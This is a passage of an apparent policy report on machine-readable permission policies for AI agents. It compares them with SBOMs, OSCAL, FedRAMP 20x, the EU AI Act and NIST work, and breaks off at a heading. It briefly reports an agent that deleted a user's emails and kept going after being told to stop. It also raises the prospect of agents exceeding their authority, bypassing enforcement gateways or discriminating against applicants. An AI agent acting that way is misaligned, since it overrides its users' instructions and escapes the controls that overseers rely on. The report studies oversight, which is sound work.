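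Comparing suppliers would also require a common measure, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) notes that the field has no agreed criteria. It recommends reporting wrongful denials, the burden on users and delay alongside the attacks prevented. *Ajar* (2026) proposes a score for the unnecessary calls that a defence still allows, weighted by how much damage they could do. An irreversible action that affects other people or their money counts 27 times as much as a reversible one that affects only the user. The weights are arbitrary, but using them is better than counting an unnecessary draft the same as a stolen payment.

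The largest omission in the research is how policies hold up over time. Researchers test a fixed policy, but Northgate's would have to survive new tools, new staff and months of complaints about blocked work. No published experiment has followed a policy through all that. The trend in Claude Code is discouraging: in June, the share of users with their own rules for skipping permission requests was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

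## What happened when governments required machine-readable files

Agent policies are too new for anyone to know how well they work over years of ordinary use, but governments have asked suppliers for two related kinds of file for much longer. One is the software bill of materials (SBOM), which lists the components in a piece of software. The other comes from compliance-as-code, the practice of writing security requirements, and evidence that they have been met, in a form that software can process.

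### The order of 2021 and the signed form

In 2020 Russian state hackers broke into US agencies through software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. President Biden responded in May 2021 with an executive order on cybersecurity, which told the Commerce Department to define the least that an SBOM must contain. The department published seven fields that July. For one component of a mail server, Northgate's entry might have looked like this:

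```
supplier:        Apache Software Foundation
component:       log4j-core
version:         2.14.1
identifier:      pkg:maven/org.apache.logging.log4j/log4j-core@2.14.1
relationship:    included in northgate-mail 5.2
author of SBOM:  Northgate
timestamp:       2021-11-30 10:05
```

A few days after that date, a serious flaw became public in Log4j, a free library that many products use to write their logs. An attacker could take over a server by sending it a line of text to record. Many companies did not know whether they had the library, because it often arrived inside another supplier's product. With an SBOM for each product, they could have searched for `log4j-core`.

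For its own software purchases, the US government relied more on suppliers' signed statements than on SBOMs. From 2022 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, required a self-attestation, in which a supplier states that it meets a requirement and no outsider checks the claim. *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (Inside Government Contracts, 2026) explains that agencies had to obtain this statement on a standard "Common Form" before they used certain software. The supplier confirmed, for example, that it checked its code for vulnerabilities. Agencies could also ask for an SBOM but did not have to.

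OMB withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026 in the memorandum *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). Vought, who directs OMB, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He added that the process had kept agencies from designing checks to suit their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies may still use the form and require SBOMs in contracts. For a cloud service, Vought tells them to ask for an SBOM of the live production environment, which is close to the auditors' demand for proof of what ran.

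Before the withdrawal, the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into the federal purchasing regulations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *OMB Relaxes Federal Contractor Software Attestation Requirements* (2026) predicts more uncertainty for suppliers now that each agency can set its own terms.

Vought's complaint is essentially that the form led to checkbox adoption. The memorandum gives no figures to support this, but the form's defenders had none either, because nobody seems to have compared suppliers that signed the form with those that did not. A regulator that wants to require agent policies should plan such a comparison from the start, so that it has data to answer with when somebody calls the requirement unproven.

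### Medical devices and the EU

Congress was stricter about medical devices. Since March 2023, US law has required makers of devices that can connect to the internet to include an SBOM when they apply to the Food and Drug Administration for permission to sell a device. The agency can refuse an application without an SBOM.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU. Since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027 they must also draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. They don't have to publish it, but the authorities can demand it. Fines for breaking the Act's main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The SBOM only has to cover a product's top-level components. Log4j was often a component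 of a component, so an SBOM that met this minimum could have left it out.

### What the SBOMs contained

Most of the SBOMs that researchers have checked lack some of the seven fields. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) cites two earlier counts. In one, only 1% of the SBOMs for a set of Docker images (software packaged ready to run) met all the minimum requirements. In the other, one of 30 files in SPDX, a common SBOM format, met them all. The remaining 29 did not name suppliers or record which component depends on which.

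Suppliers are only partly to blame for incomplete software bills of materials (SBOMs). They usually generate SBOMs with standard tools, and *sbom-unifier* (2026) notes that these tools sometimes leave even required fields blank.

Tools also differ in which packages they list. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested Syft, a widely used open-source tool. In a JavaScript project that used the package manager npm, Syft listed all 2,249 packages that the finished program needs and none of the 4,930 that developers use only to build and test it. In two projects that used other package managers, it listed both kinds in full. A buyer who received an SBOM with 2,249 entries from one supplier and one with 7,179 from another could conclude that the second product was far more complicated, when the only difference might be the package manager. Another popular tool, Trivy, is designed to leave out packages used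 only in development, but a bug lets some of them through.

Even when two tools list the same component, they may record it differently. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) compared how Trivy and Syft handle a standard Ruby file. Trivy gives each component's name and version, while Syft adds the processor type to the end of the version. A program that searches for the exact version would find the component in one SBOM and miss it in the other. Calder had the same trouble with `bcc` and `blind_copy`, though software packages should be much easier to name than an agent's tools, because public registries already give each package an official name.

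SBOMs can miss some of the software they are meant to list. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images on Docker Hub, a public library of packaged software. About half contained software that a developer had installed by hand, and well-known SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of those installations.

All this affects the number outsiders care about most, a product's count of known vulnerabilities. Another study that *Software Dark Matter* cites ran nine tools on one application, and they reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable components. Part of that spread comes from the vulnerability databases rather than the component lists. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a review of the research, reports that analysis tools disagree even when they start from the same SBOM. An insurer that based premiums on these counts would charge customers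 partly according to which scanner they chose.

### Few recipients used them

A 2022 Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations found that 76% were working on adopting SBOMs, according to *SBOM Challenges for Developers* (2025), but it also found doubts about what customers would gain. Three years later, *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that few organisations produced SBOMs or attestations and that recipients were not yet using them. It suggests that interviewees may still have seen these documents as compliance "checkboxes" that nobody strictly enforced. *Augmenting Software Bills of Materials with Software Vulnerability Description* (2025) cites a study in which only 46% of the open-source projects that used SBOM tools published an SBOM.

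Recipients have an understandable reason for ignoring SBOMs. An SBOM that lists a vulnerable version of Log4j does not show whether the product runs the faulty code. Suppliers can answer that in a companion file called a VEX, but few do. *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (2026) reports that participants at a US government meeting in July 2025 said that use of VEX remained low, that the data in SBOMs was still not good enough, and that producing a good SBOM with the tools took work. They were more hopeful than in earlier years, since there had been no tools in 2021.

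There is little evidence that SBOMs save time in an emergency. One US cabinet department told a federal review board that it had spent 33,000 hours responding to the Log4j flaw, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of response times with and without SBOMs. The best support from the July 2025 meeting is one participant's remark that an organisation with SBOMs need not analyse all the source code again whenever a new version comes out. An agency could learn more with a simple drill in which two teams search the same products for a named component and only one team has the SBOMs.

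### From checking settings to checking paperwork

Compliance-as-code is older than SBOM mandates. Since the late 2000s, NIST has maintained SCAP, a set of formats for checking a computer's settings automatically. If a rule requires a computer to lock an account after three failed logins, a SCAP file specifies the setting, its required value and how to read the current value. A scanner then checks the computer and reports a pass or a fail. This works well because every copy of an operating system stores the setting in the same place. But the scan can't show whether a manager reviews the list of accounts every quarter.

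OSCAL, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language, covers the paperwork around such checks. NIST developed it with FedRAMP, the US programme that vets cloud services for federal agencies, and released version 1.0.0 in 2021. OSCAL divides an audit into linked files. Suppose Northgate sells an online complaints service to an agency, and both want to follow one requirement, control AC-7 in NIST's standard list, from start to finish:

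| OSCAL file | What it would contain for AC-7 |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | The requirement, with blanks: limit failed logins to [number] within [period] |
| Profile | The values for this kind of service: 3 failures within 15 minutes |
| System security plan | Northgate's account of how it complies: "The login service locks the account after the third failure" |
| Assessment plan | What the assessor will do: enter wrong passwords on a test account |
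| Assessment results | What the assessor saw, and a finding: the account locked after the tenth failure, so "not satisfied" |
| Plan of action | Who will correct the fault, and by when |

Each file uses the same identifier for the control, `ac-7`, so a program can follow it through all of them. An agency with forty suppliers could list every supplier that failed AC-7, or every control that no assessor had tested, which it could not do with Word documents. Mavračić's codes for clauses in outside frameworks have the same purpose, but OSCAL also has a place for an assessor's finding, which a Policy Card lacks.

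The system security plan is the weak part because Northgate's sentence about the third failure is ordinary prose inside a structured file. OSCAL helps software find the sentence and confirm that it is there, but only the assessor's test revealed that the account locked after the tenth failure. If Northgate described its email rule in the same way, the plan would be no better as evidence than a memo. Northgate could provide more useful evidence by linking the plan to version 7, with its hash, and recording the result of sending a test message to Lee.

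### Why suppliers ignored OSCAL

In a January 2026 proposal, FedRAMP traced federal security plans back to the 1980s. NIST reviewed a large batch of them in 1990 and could not tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". FedRAMP admits that its current plans are at best a slight improvement on a 1998 template. People still write paragraphs about each control for other people to read.

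OSCAL was meant to change this, but almost nobody used it while it was voluntary. FedRAMP processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under Rev5, its older route, and no supplier submitted its package in OSCAL. Formal participants in the first pilot of its newer route had to supply machine-readable material, but none chose OSCAL to structure it. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026) dates the first submissions to 2022, a "fresh start" to 2024 and the shutdown of FedRAMP's own OSCAL work to 2025, after which industry took over the task.

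FedRAMP blames a chicken-and-egg problem in which agencies had no machine-readable packages to read, so suppliers had no one to write them for. It therefore proposed refusing, from 30 September 2026, any new Rev5 package that was not machine-readable. Suppliers objected, and FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) acknowledged that a significant majority of comments raised deep concerns about complexity. FedRAMP postponed the change to 2027 and limited the full requirement to services in the highest security class. Other services may submit most of their material as lightly structured text.

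The proposal also argued that no single format was necessary, because software can convert one structured format into another. That is true of a file's structure, but the disagreements between SBOM tools suggest that its meaning is harder to convert.

### Evidence from the live system

FedRAMP's newer route, 20x, starts from the system instead of the plan. The supplier has to meet Key Security Indicators, which describe outcomes, and back its claims with automated checks wherever it can. Northgate might run a daily script that reads the limit on failed logins from the live login service and publishes the result as structured data. If an engineer raised the limit to ten, the next day's result would show it.

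In its January proposal for Rev5, FedRAMP called such data "deterministic telemetry", meaning data that comes directly from an authoritative source and that somebody else could reproduce. It excluded anything generative AI had written, for much the same reason that Kaptein and colleagues want identical inputs to give identical verdicts. In the revised plan, FedRAMP encourages but does not require deterministic telemetry for the two higher Rev5 classes.

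The first pilot of 20x produced 12 authorisations from 26 submissions by September 2025, according to FedRAMP's timeline. A second pilot, for more sensitive services, attracted 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) reported that reviews in this pilot went much faster when suppliers used consistent schemas, clearly defined what would count as a failure, and had an assessor read the code behind the checks. Reading the code matters because suppliers write the checks themselves, and a script that only tests whether a login limit exists would pass a limit of 10,000. Assessors were unsure how deep their testing had to go.

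In June 2026, FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) announced that 20x was no longer a pilot. 20x opened in August, first for an entry-level class and then for two higher ones. *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that Perplexity, an AI company, had become the first to earn a full certificate in Class C, roughly the old "moderate" level. By then, seven services had the entry-level certificate and nearly 100 products had begun the process.

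Services on the older route must also change. FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* replaces Word and Excel templates with simple JSON files or, in some cases, optional OSCAL. It also replaces the system security plan with a record of security decisions, on the grounds that a supplier's plans matter less than what it did. Schellman's *Navigating CMMC and FedRAMP Together*, from a firm that assesses suppliers, notes that this record must cover every applicable rule and control and stay current.

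Most of the current dates come from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines*. The one for vulnerabilities is in a separate schedule from FedRAMP.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 7 December 2026 | 20x services must follow the new rules on finding and reporting vulnerabilities, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 |
| 1 January 2027 | New Rev5 applications and all existing 20x services must follow the 2026 rules |
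| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | Any service that does not fully follow the rules loses its certificate |
| 31 December 2028 | The 2026 rules expire |

### Did approval become faster?

FedRAMP approvals became much faster, but not because of machine-readable files. In late 2024, final authorisation took more than a year and sometimes almost two. By September 2025, FedRAMP had cut its final review to under 30 days and cleared a backlog of nearly 90 services (FedRAMP, 2025). It completed 131 Rev5 authorisations that financial year, compared with just over 350 authorisations in its first 13 years.

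All 131 went through the old process, which used written plans. FedRAMP had moved nearly all its staff onto the backlog. Its board had also changed the final review to check that agencies have enough information to judge the risk, rather than try to remove all risk. The extra staff and lower bar would probably have sped up reviews on their own.

There is little evidence on 20x yet. Perplexity received its certificate about two months after its class opened, but it is only one company, and those dates don't show how long the review took. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs FedRAMP, hopes to cut approval times by up to half. A fair test would compare how long similar services take on each of the two routes, including the supplier's own preparation time, which FedRAMP's 30-day figure excludes.

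### Whether anyone checks, and who pays

An investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, describes a serious failure of the old process. In 2020 FedRAMP's reviewers asked Microsoft for diagrams showing where its government cloud service, GCC High, encrypted data in transit, but they never got the detail they wanted. In late 2024 FedRAMP authorised the service anyway, largely because agencies across Washington were already using it. Microsoft says that it supplied comprehensive documentation and that there was no standard for the diagrams.

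A standard format would have removed that excuse, but it would not have helped with the larger problem that FedRAMP felt unable to refuse a product the Justice Department and others already depended on. A regulator could face the same problem with a popular agent.

ProPublica also points to a conflict of interest, because the supplier hires and pays the outside assessors, who are supposed to be independent. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two firms had privately warned FedRAMP that they could not get a full picture of GCC High. One of them, Kratos, stands by its official assessment. 20x also uses assessors, so machine-readable evidence does not remove this conflict. The evidence may reduce the damage if FedRAMP can examine the same data itself. But FedRAMP has about two dozen employees and its smallest budget in a decade, and people who have worked for it told ProPublica that it is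 now little more than a rubber stamp. GSA says the programme has stronger oversight than before.

Agencies may not always read what they receive either. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US government's audit office, examined eight cloud systems in daily use at four agencies. For two of the systems, the agency could not show that it had reviewed the supplier's regular security reports. For three, it could not show that it had collected and reviewed the audit logs. Eight systems are too few to represent the whole government. FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026), a preview of its rules, requires agencies to have tools that can take in both OSCAL and JSON, though having the tools doesn't guarantee that anyone looks at the output.

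Another criticism is that the 2026 rules make suppliers harder to compare. According to Crowell & Moring's *Time for a Change*, suppliers largely define and justify their own security methods under these rules. FedRAMP welcomes this freedom and credits it with releasing security teams from "checkbox compliance". It probably does produce more honest evidence, because suppliers can report on what they actually run. But two suppliers may use quite different checks to prove the same indicator, so an agency has to read both to compare them. Agent policies involve the same trade-off, and FedRAMP's experience suggests that suppliers adopt the looser format more readily.

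### How agent policies differ from both

| | SBOM | FedRAMP 20x evidence | Agent's permission policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the file describe or control the system? | Describes it | Describes it, partly through automated checks | Controls it, if every action passes through the policy engine |
| Who can check it? | Anyone who has the software, though tools disagree | An assessor whom the supplier pays, then FedRAMP | Someone with access to the running system |
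| Who reads it? | Few recipients so far | FedRAMP, and agencies unevenly | The policy engine, at every call |
| What happens if it is wrong? | A vulnerable component may go unnoticed | The supplier can lose its certificate | The agent does something harmful or can't do its work |

The third row is the most encouraging for supporters of a shared policy format. A faulty SBOM doesn't affect how the product runs, so a supplier can send one out for years without anything prompting a correction. A policy that blocks too much soon draws complaints, as it would at Calder, but one that allows too much may go unnoticed for months, like an SBOM that leaves out Log4j.

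An agent's policy is harder for outsiders to check than an SBOM. A customer who has a copy of a program can generate a second SBOM and compare it with the original. Researchers can also study SBOMs in bulk, and *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) mentions a collection of 78,612 that one team gathered from public archives and graded automatically. Companies usually keep an agent's policy private, and even a published copy would not prove that the agent ran under that policy. FedRAMP's daily checks of a live system are therefore a better model than the SBOM for evidence about agents.

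An SBOM is also easier to check for completeness than a permission policy. Once everyone agrees what counts as a part, an examiner can count the entries missing from an SBOM, such as `log4j-core` in a mail server. There is no complete list of limits to compare a permission policy with. The seven-field test would be easy to copy for agents, with required fields for an owner, a version and a default, but Northgate's version 9, which allows everything, could pass it. A useful test for policies would have to start from actions that the agent should not take and count how many the policy allows.

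Another difference is that the engine blocks any action a default-deny policy leaves out, whereas a component left out of an SBOM is still in the software without the reader knowing. A regulator could therefore tolerate an incomplete policy much more easily than an incomplete SBOM. It would first need to confirm that the default takes effect, because in Calder's copied rule the default did not.

OSCAL's history suggests that a regulator should not expect suppliers to adopt a format just because it is well designed. Suppliers ignored OSCAL while they could get the same approval with Word documents. Nearly 100 products entered 20x within months of its opening, when doing so offered access to federal customers. Companies would presumably adopt an agent policy format if it offered a similar reward.

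FedRAMP's penalties transfer less well to AI agents. A service that breaks the rules loses its certificate, with public notice, and can regain it by showing that it now complies. Dishonesty can also lead to prosecution. ProPublica reports that the Justice Department has indicted a former Accenture employee for allegedly misleading agencies about a cloud platform's security. She has pleaded not guilty, and Accenture faces no charges. For existing 20x services, the longest grace periods run for 13 months, from January 2027 to February 2028. That is reasonable for a company converting its documents, but an agent with a faulty email rule could send many messages to Otherfirm in that time.

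## What regulators could do with an agent's policy

FedRAMP can refuse a supplier access to federal customers, so suppliers eventually send what it asks for. European regulators will soon have similar power over some agents under the EU AI Act. A permission policy could contribute to the documents and logs that the Act requires, although the Act doesn't require the policy itself.

The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as toys, the date is now 2 August 2028. Northgate's email agent would probably not count as high-risk. But suppose Northgate buys a second agent to read job applications, rank the candidates and write to them. Filtering job applications is on the list. The agent's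 policy might look like this:

```
policy:   recruitment-agent
version:  3
default:  deny

rule invitations
  allow     send_invitation
  when      recipient has applied for this vacancy

rule rejections
  escalate  send_rejection
```

The Act divides the duties between the provider, here the supplier that built the agent, and the deployer, here Northgate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The supplier must write technical documentation before selling the agent, keep it up to date, and hold it for ten years. Annex IV lists the contents, including the system's purpose and design, signed and dated test reports, the measures for human oversight, and later changes. A policy file would help document the oversight measures and later changes, because it shows that rejections go to a person and its history shows when that rule was added. It doesn't show how the agent ranks candidates or whether it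 ranks women lower, and discrimination is a main reason recruitment is on the list of high-risk uses.

The documentation also describes the product as sold, but Northgate may edit the policy afterwards. The supplier can document its default rules and any limits that customers cannot remove, but only Northgate can show which rules it uses. If Northgate's changes altered the agent's intended purpose, it could take on the supplier's duties. A regulator could date such a change by comparing versions of the policy.

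High-risk systems must also log events automatically, and the supplier and Northgate must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. Mavračić's card for a bank sets a 90-day retention period, which would be too short if the bank's agent were high-risk. The Act lists specific log fields only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a distance. For other systems, it sets only the purposes of the logs, such as identifying risks and major changes.

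A decision log would serve those purposes well for the agent's actions, but the agent can pass someone over without making a tool call. If it ranks an applicant too low for an interview, the applicant may hear nothing, and the log would contain no entry for them. A regulator looking for discrimination would also need the rankings.

For human oversight, the supplier must design the system so that people can understand its limits, override it, stop it safely and stay alert to the tendency to rely on a machine's output. The policy shows that a person has to approve each rejection, and the log could record who did so and how quickly, but neither shows whether that person understood the case. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command, and a log of their approvals would have shown nothing wrong. The stop function also needs a practical test, since the agent that deleted Summer Yue's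 emails kept going after she sent messages telling it to stop. An inspector could stop Northgate's agent and time how long it takes to halt.

Northgate, as the deployer, must follow the supplier's instructions, monitor the agent, suspend it if it becomes dangerous, and assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. Permission policies could be especially useful for checking whether Northgate follows the instructions. If the supplier shipped them with a baseline policy in Cedar, a solver could check whether Northgate's version permits anything the baseline forbids. Northgate would still need personnel records to prove that its reviewers had been trained.

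After the sale, the supplier has to collect and analyse data on the agent's performance throughout its lifetime. The supplier could see from many customers' logs, for instance, that reviewers began overturning far more of the agent's rejections after an update. But it can analyse only what customers share, and Northgate may have good reason not to share applicants' personal data. A count of verdicts also doesn't measure whether the agent chose good candidates.

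No harmonised standard or official guidance under the Act seems to mention machine-readable permissions for agents. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one gets a legal advantage described below. A few fields for agents, such as the policy version and the verdict, would probably fit best in ISO/IEC 24970, a standard for AI logging that is still being developed.

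### What NIST has and has not published

US standards work on agents is voluntary, but agencies often later put its terms into contracts and rules. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set out the plan for the NCCoE project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask several questions that directly concern permission policies. One is how to give an agent "least privilege", meaning no more access than its task needs, when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do. Another is who decides how sensitive information is once an agent has combined it from several sources, which is the difficulty with Ana's minutes. They also ask how an agent can log its actions and intent in a tamper-proof record, and how to trace each action to a person's authorisation.

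The paper lists six standards that the project might use. Most deal with proving who an agent is and passing on a user's rights. Only Next Generation Access Control is mainly a way of expressing the policies themselves, as a graph of users, resources and their attributes. The list doesn't include Rego or Cedar. The first phase would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, so it would cover Northgate's recruitment agent but not an applicant's agent that sends a hundred applications.

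The NCCoE plans to produce a practice guide, with examples that it builds in its laboratories from commercial products. Engineers at Northgate could copy an example. A regulator might learn from it which controls are realistic to demand, but could not enforce it as a file format.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's description of a conference session on 10 November, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). One respondent was SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software. In a blog post on its *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID argues that authorisation policies should be signed and portable, so that other systems can verify them independently. It also wants each request for extra permission to be understandable on its own, so that somebody can review it later. This second idea would be easy to adopt and would help a regulator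 more than most features of a file format. An auditor can do little with an approval for `python3 setup.py` if nobody recorded what the script was going to do.

The OpenID Foundation (2026) was more cautious in its March response to a separate NIST request about agent security. It noted that people expect fine-grained control from identity and access systems that are still maturing. The foundation publishes AuthZEN, so it has reason to be optimistic about such systems, which makes its caution somewhat more credible.

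NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August blog post that draws on the comments, reports that many people share their passwords with agents or run them under their own accounts, which weakens logs as evidence. If Ana did this, the mail server would record that she had sent a rejection, and a regulator could not tell whether she or the agent had sent it. NIST wants each agent to have its own identity and credentials, linked to the person or system that operates it. Northgate's sample log entry also lacks this information, and a regulator should require it.

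NIST also warns in the post about approval fatigue and says there may be no standards for dealing with it. One reader objected in a comment that permissions control what an agent can access but not how it uses that access. The recruitment agent has essentially this problem, because it can treat candidates unfairly while using only permitted tools.

*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series on 27 October. NIST had said that the second post would cover principles for durable agent design. By mid-November the NCCoE had released a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. It now takes feedback on a rolling basis. More than nine months after the concept paper, however, the NCCoE was still gathering views on whether to build a demonstration and had not published the draft project description.

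Another NIST project, on control overlays, would be more directly useful to regulators. An overlay is a selection of controls from SP 800-53, the list that includes AC-7 (the limit on failed logins), adapted to a particular kind of system. An overlay for agents could tell an assessor which controls to test, and the assessor could record the findings in OSCAL. NIST announced the project in August 2025 and proposed separate overlays for single agents and groups of agents. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the only draft text so far is a January 2026 outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts rather than taking actions. The latest update to the page, on 20 October 2026, changed the project's name to match new federal wording.

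In September NIST (2026) issued final guidelines on protecting access tokens, which let software use an account. The guidelines matter because someone who steals an agent's token may be able to use the account without passing through the enforcement point. NIST has also held listening sessions on the obstacles to using agents in finance, health care and education. The law firm Pillsbury expects these sessions to inform later standards and guidance. Regulators in those fields are probably better able than NIST to specify what an agent must never do, because they know which mistakes are dangerous.

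### Singapore's framework and a financial regulator

Singapore's advice on permissions goes further. Its Infocomm Media Development Authority published a *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit in advance which tools and data an agent can reach, and to decide which steps need a person's approval, such as irreversible ones. It also recommends checking over time whether human oversight still works. Northgate could turn the first two recommendations into rules almost directly. The framework is voluntary and doesn't prescribe a file format.

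FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, covered AI agents in its annual oversight report of December 2025. It warned that an agent might act beyond the authority its user intended, and that a long chain of steps can be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider how to track agents' actions and restrict what the agents can do. The report created no new duties and left the form of the restrictions to the firms.

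Brokerage firms must keep many of their electronic records either in storage that nobody can overwrite or with a complete trail of changes. A financial regulator could extend that kind of rule to agents' decision logs without waiting for a common policy language.

### Investigating an incident

Suppose the recruitment agent sends 300 rejections in one night, and several applicants complain that it turned away everybody over 50. The regulator could ask for the policy in force that night, the decision log and the mail server's list of sent messages, which together would narrow down what went wrong.

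| What the regulator finds | Where the fault probably is |
|---|---|
| The policy allowed rejections without approval | In the rule, so the next step is to find out who wrote or changed it |
| The policy escalated them, and a person approved all 300 | In the review, especially if the approvals took a few seconds each |
| The policy escalated them, nobody approved, and the emails went out anyway | In the enforcement point, which may have been in advisory mode |
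| The mail server lists emails that are missing from the log | In the installation, because the agent had a way around the gateway, or in the log itself |

None of these findings explains why the agent chose older applicants. To find out, the regulator would have to test the ranking, for example by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in age. But the table helps separate the supplier's responsibility from Northgate's, which can otherwise take months of argument.

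A weak format causes relatively few problems in this kind of investigation. The regulator already knows about the harm and has a narrow question to answer. Odd tool names are only a nuisance, because an engineer at Northgate can explain them, and the regulator can check a misleading file against other records. The Act also helps preserve the evidence. A provider investigating a serious incident may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes until it has informed the authorities.

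The main limitation is that the regulator acts only after the harm. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that NIST's safety playbook leaves victims "dangerously exposed". A log helps victims only if somebody can obtain it. The Act gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role, but not a right to the log itself. They would depend on the regulator to read it, and keeping the log for six months may not be long enough if a case is slow to reach court.

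### Collecting policies routinely

A regulator could instead require companies to file their policies at regular intervals. With the files in one place, it could search them for `default: allow`, or notice that forty companies had dropped the approval step for rejections after the same software update. If researchers found that a popular calendar tool could leak data, the regulator could warn every company whose agent was allowed to use it, without waiting for somebody to suffer harm.

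The work involved is considerable, though. Suppose 5,000 companies each file one policy a month and an examiner needs an hour to read it:

5,000 × 12 × 1 hour = 60,000 hours a year

That would occupy about 38 examiners, each working 1,600 hours a year. One examiner could instead spend those 1,600 hours on 100 two-day inspections of running systems, which would also show whether anybody enforced the policies. Software could do much of the reading, but it could not reliably identify dangerous policies until companies share a vocabulary for tools and actions.

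Filing creates other problems. Policies may change every week, so a monthly copy would often be out of date. A central archive would also show an attacker which domains each company trusts and which payments need no approval. Experience with SBOMs suggests that many files would go unread, yet companies could point out that they had submitted them and heard no objection.

Regulators could more cheaply require companies to keep every version of the policy and produce any of them within, say, two working days of a request. Companies could file only a hash whenever the policy changed, which would keep its contents private but let regulators detect if an old version was later rewritten. Under the Act, a company that gives an authority misleading information in response to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover. This would deter companies from submitting false files,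 but they could still write weak policies.

### Presuming that a company complies

Under the third use, if a company's policy file met an official standard, the law would presume that the company complied with the corresponding duty, and a regulator who disagreed would have to prove otherwise. The Act already has a mechanism for this. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, systems that conform to the standard are presumed to meet the requirements it covers.

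With a presumption of compliance, small companies would know what to do without hiring lawyers, and regulators could concentrate on companies that chose another way to comply. Suppliers ignored OSCAL until they had something to gain from machine-readable evidence, and the presumption would give them a strong incentive to produce such evidence.

But it would also make any weakness in the format much more harmful. Suppose the standard required an owner, a version number, a default of deny, and human approval for every rejection. Version 3 of the recruitment policy, with an owner added, would pass. The agent could still leave every applicant over 50 without an invitation, because that involves no rejection and so needs no approval. Northgate's human oversight would be presumed adequate even though no human had seen the decision.

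In an investigation, a weak format may mislead one inspector about one company. In routine filing, it wastes time and may give false reassurance, but the regulator can still ask more questions. A legal presumption applies the same mistake to every company that meets the standard, and it affects later investigations because each company can use its file as a defence. It also gives companies a reason to do only the minimum. American judges gradually came to accept employers' policies as evidence of fair treatment even though no statute required it, and a presumption would require judges to accept such evidence.

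The Act adds to the danger by letting providers assess their own compliance for most of the listed high-risk uses, including recruitment, without requiring an outside body to examine the system before sale. The same company would therefore often both apply a policy standard and check its own compliance with it. A supplier can also give its agent a new tool in an afternoon, while standards take years to revise.

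A narrower presumption might keep some of the benefit. If Northgate had a valid hardware attestation, or an inspector had checked its installation, the law could presume that version 3 was running on the night in question, without presuming anything about whether version 3 was a good policy. Another model is Ohio's law, which since 2018 has given companies a defence against some lawsuits over data breaches if they have, and comply with, a written security programme that reasonably conforms to a recognised framework. A law on agents could similarly require test results from the running system, and let the defence lapse if the company added a tool without retesting.

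### Staff, tools and legal powers

Even examining a policy only after an incident requires skills that few regulators have. Somebody has to read Rego or Cedar well enough to notice that a missing field has switched off a prohibition. That person would work with a specialist in the field concerned. For a hiring agent, this could be an employment lawyer, who may not recognise an unsafe default but would know unlawful reasons for rejecting an applicant that an engineer may miss.

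The team would need software to verify signatures and hashes, replay logged calls and send test calls to a running agent. It would also need old versions of the policy engines, because Rego and Microsoft's specification have both changed, so a current engine might not reproduce an old decision. Regulators in different countries could share these old versions and the replay software, because the calculation is the same even where the law differs.

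Legal powers are just as important. A regulator that can demand only the policy and log has to rely on Northgate's own records. Regulators should also be able to test the live system at short notice and get the list of sent messages from the company that hosts Northgate's mail.

The EU AI Act gives authorities broad access to documentation, but they can demand a high-risk system's source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient. A policy written in Rego is both a document and code, so a company that doesn't want to share it could argue that the source code conditions apply. The Commission could settle this by stating in guidance that an agent's permission policy is part of the technical documentation, whatever language it is written in.

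## What insurers and buyers could do with an agent's policy

Insurers and procurement officers usually can't force Northgate to share its permission policy, but if it refuses, an insurer can decline to cover its agent and a buyer can choose another supplier. Both could start asking for permission policies now, without waiting for a law or a standard. So far, many US insurers have found it simpler to exclude losses caused by AI from their coverage.

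### Exclusions for AI losses

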